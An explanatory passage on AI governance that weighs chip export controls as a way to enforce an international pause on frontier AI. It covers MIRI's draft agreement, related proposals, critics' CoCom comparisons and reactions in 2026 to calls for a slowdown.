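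States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If they tried to build dangerous AI anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. Chip denial is therefore only one part of the plan, and it targets states with much less compute than China.

The draft also restricts AI research, because otherwise the limit of 16 chips would soon be too high. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today. If the number of chips needed fell threefold a year, 16 chips could do the same job in the same time after about six years. If it fell sixfold a year, they could do so in less than four. Scher and colleagues think such restrictions are enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This part of the plan has little precedent among supplier cartels, which mostly controlled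 goods and had trouble containing knowledge.

They considered going further by dismantling existing chips and chip factories, after which a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using current AI. But this means a member that quits could start training again quickly, just as North Korea restarted its reactor within months of leaving its deal.

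Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a similar plan. States that sign would get technical help, and those that refuse would lose access to high-end hardware. An international agency could lower the limit on compute as algorithms improve.

Other proposals would use chip denial without a general pause. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a club of states that would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and keep chips from non-members. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), want to keep AI chips away from rogue actors, much as governments guard bomb material. Between great powers, they would rely more on the threat of sabotage.

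### Why critics doubt it would work

Galeev and Sastry argue that CoCom had nearly ideal conditions and still let restricted technology through. China is a more capable opponent than the Soviet Union, sells to the whole world, and has recruited engineers from ASML and TSMC. They quote Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of American export controls, who compared acting without allies to "damming half the river". Merton also expects the Cold War approach to be inadequate against China's more dynamic industry.

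These are good arguments against expecting the controls to keep China behind indefinitely. But a pause may need only a few years, and a leaky embargo can still slow a program that needs tens of thousands of chips. The bigger difficulty is that a pause has less room for error, because it fails if a holdout catches up even once.

Even supporters think the method is getting weaker. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He rates better algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of chips to untracked owners as only difficult to reverse. He also worries that AI that can do AI research would let a holdout improve its methods without many skilled people. He can't say when it will be too late, so he wants governments to start tracking chips before they decide whether to pause.

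Chinese commentators tend to stress the move to domestic chips, but not all of them claim it will close the gap soon. In Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang says the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". He blames the cost of large training clusters and says advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck in chipmaking. The state-run paper has little reason to exaggerate the effect of American controls, which makes the admission somewhat more credible.

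### Calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower frontier AI development. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that leaders at OpenAI and Google also supported a coordinated slowdown. This was unusual because the companies that buy the most chips were asking for restraint.

Governments were much less interested. Within days, Trump called the idea a conspiracy that helped China, Chinese state media called it an American plan to contain China, and European governments said halting AI was not an option (Hsiao 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). The US and China each suspected that a slowdown would benefit the other, so the joint pause in MIRI's draft seems far off.

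Washington is nevertheless tightening chip controls. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes Trump telling Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", days after his administration restricted chip rentals. GZERO Media expects Congress to add more export controls to its annual defense bill.

These measures could later help enforce a pause, because they give officials practice in tracking chips and checking who uses them. For now they follow CoCom's model, in which the United States tries to slow a rival while its own companies keep going. They may also make China less willing to join a pause, since it has growing reason to see any limit on chips as an attempt to hold it back.
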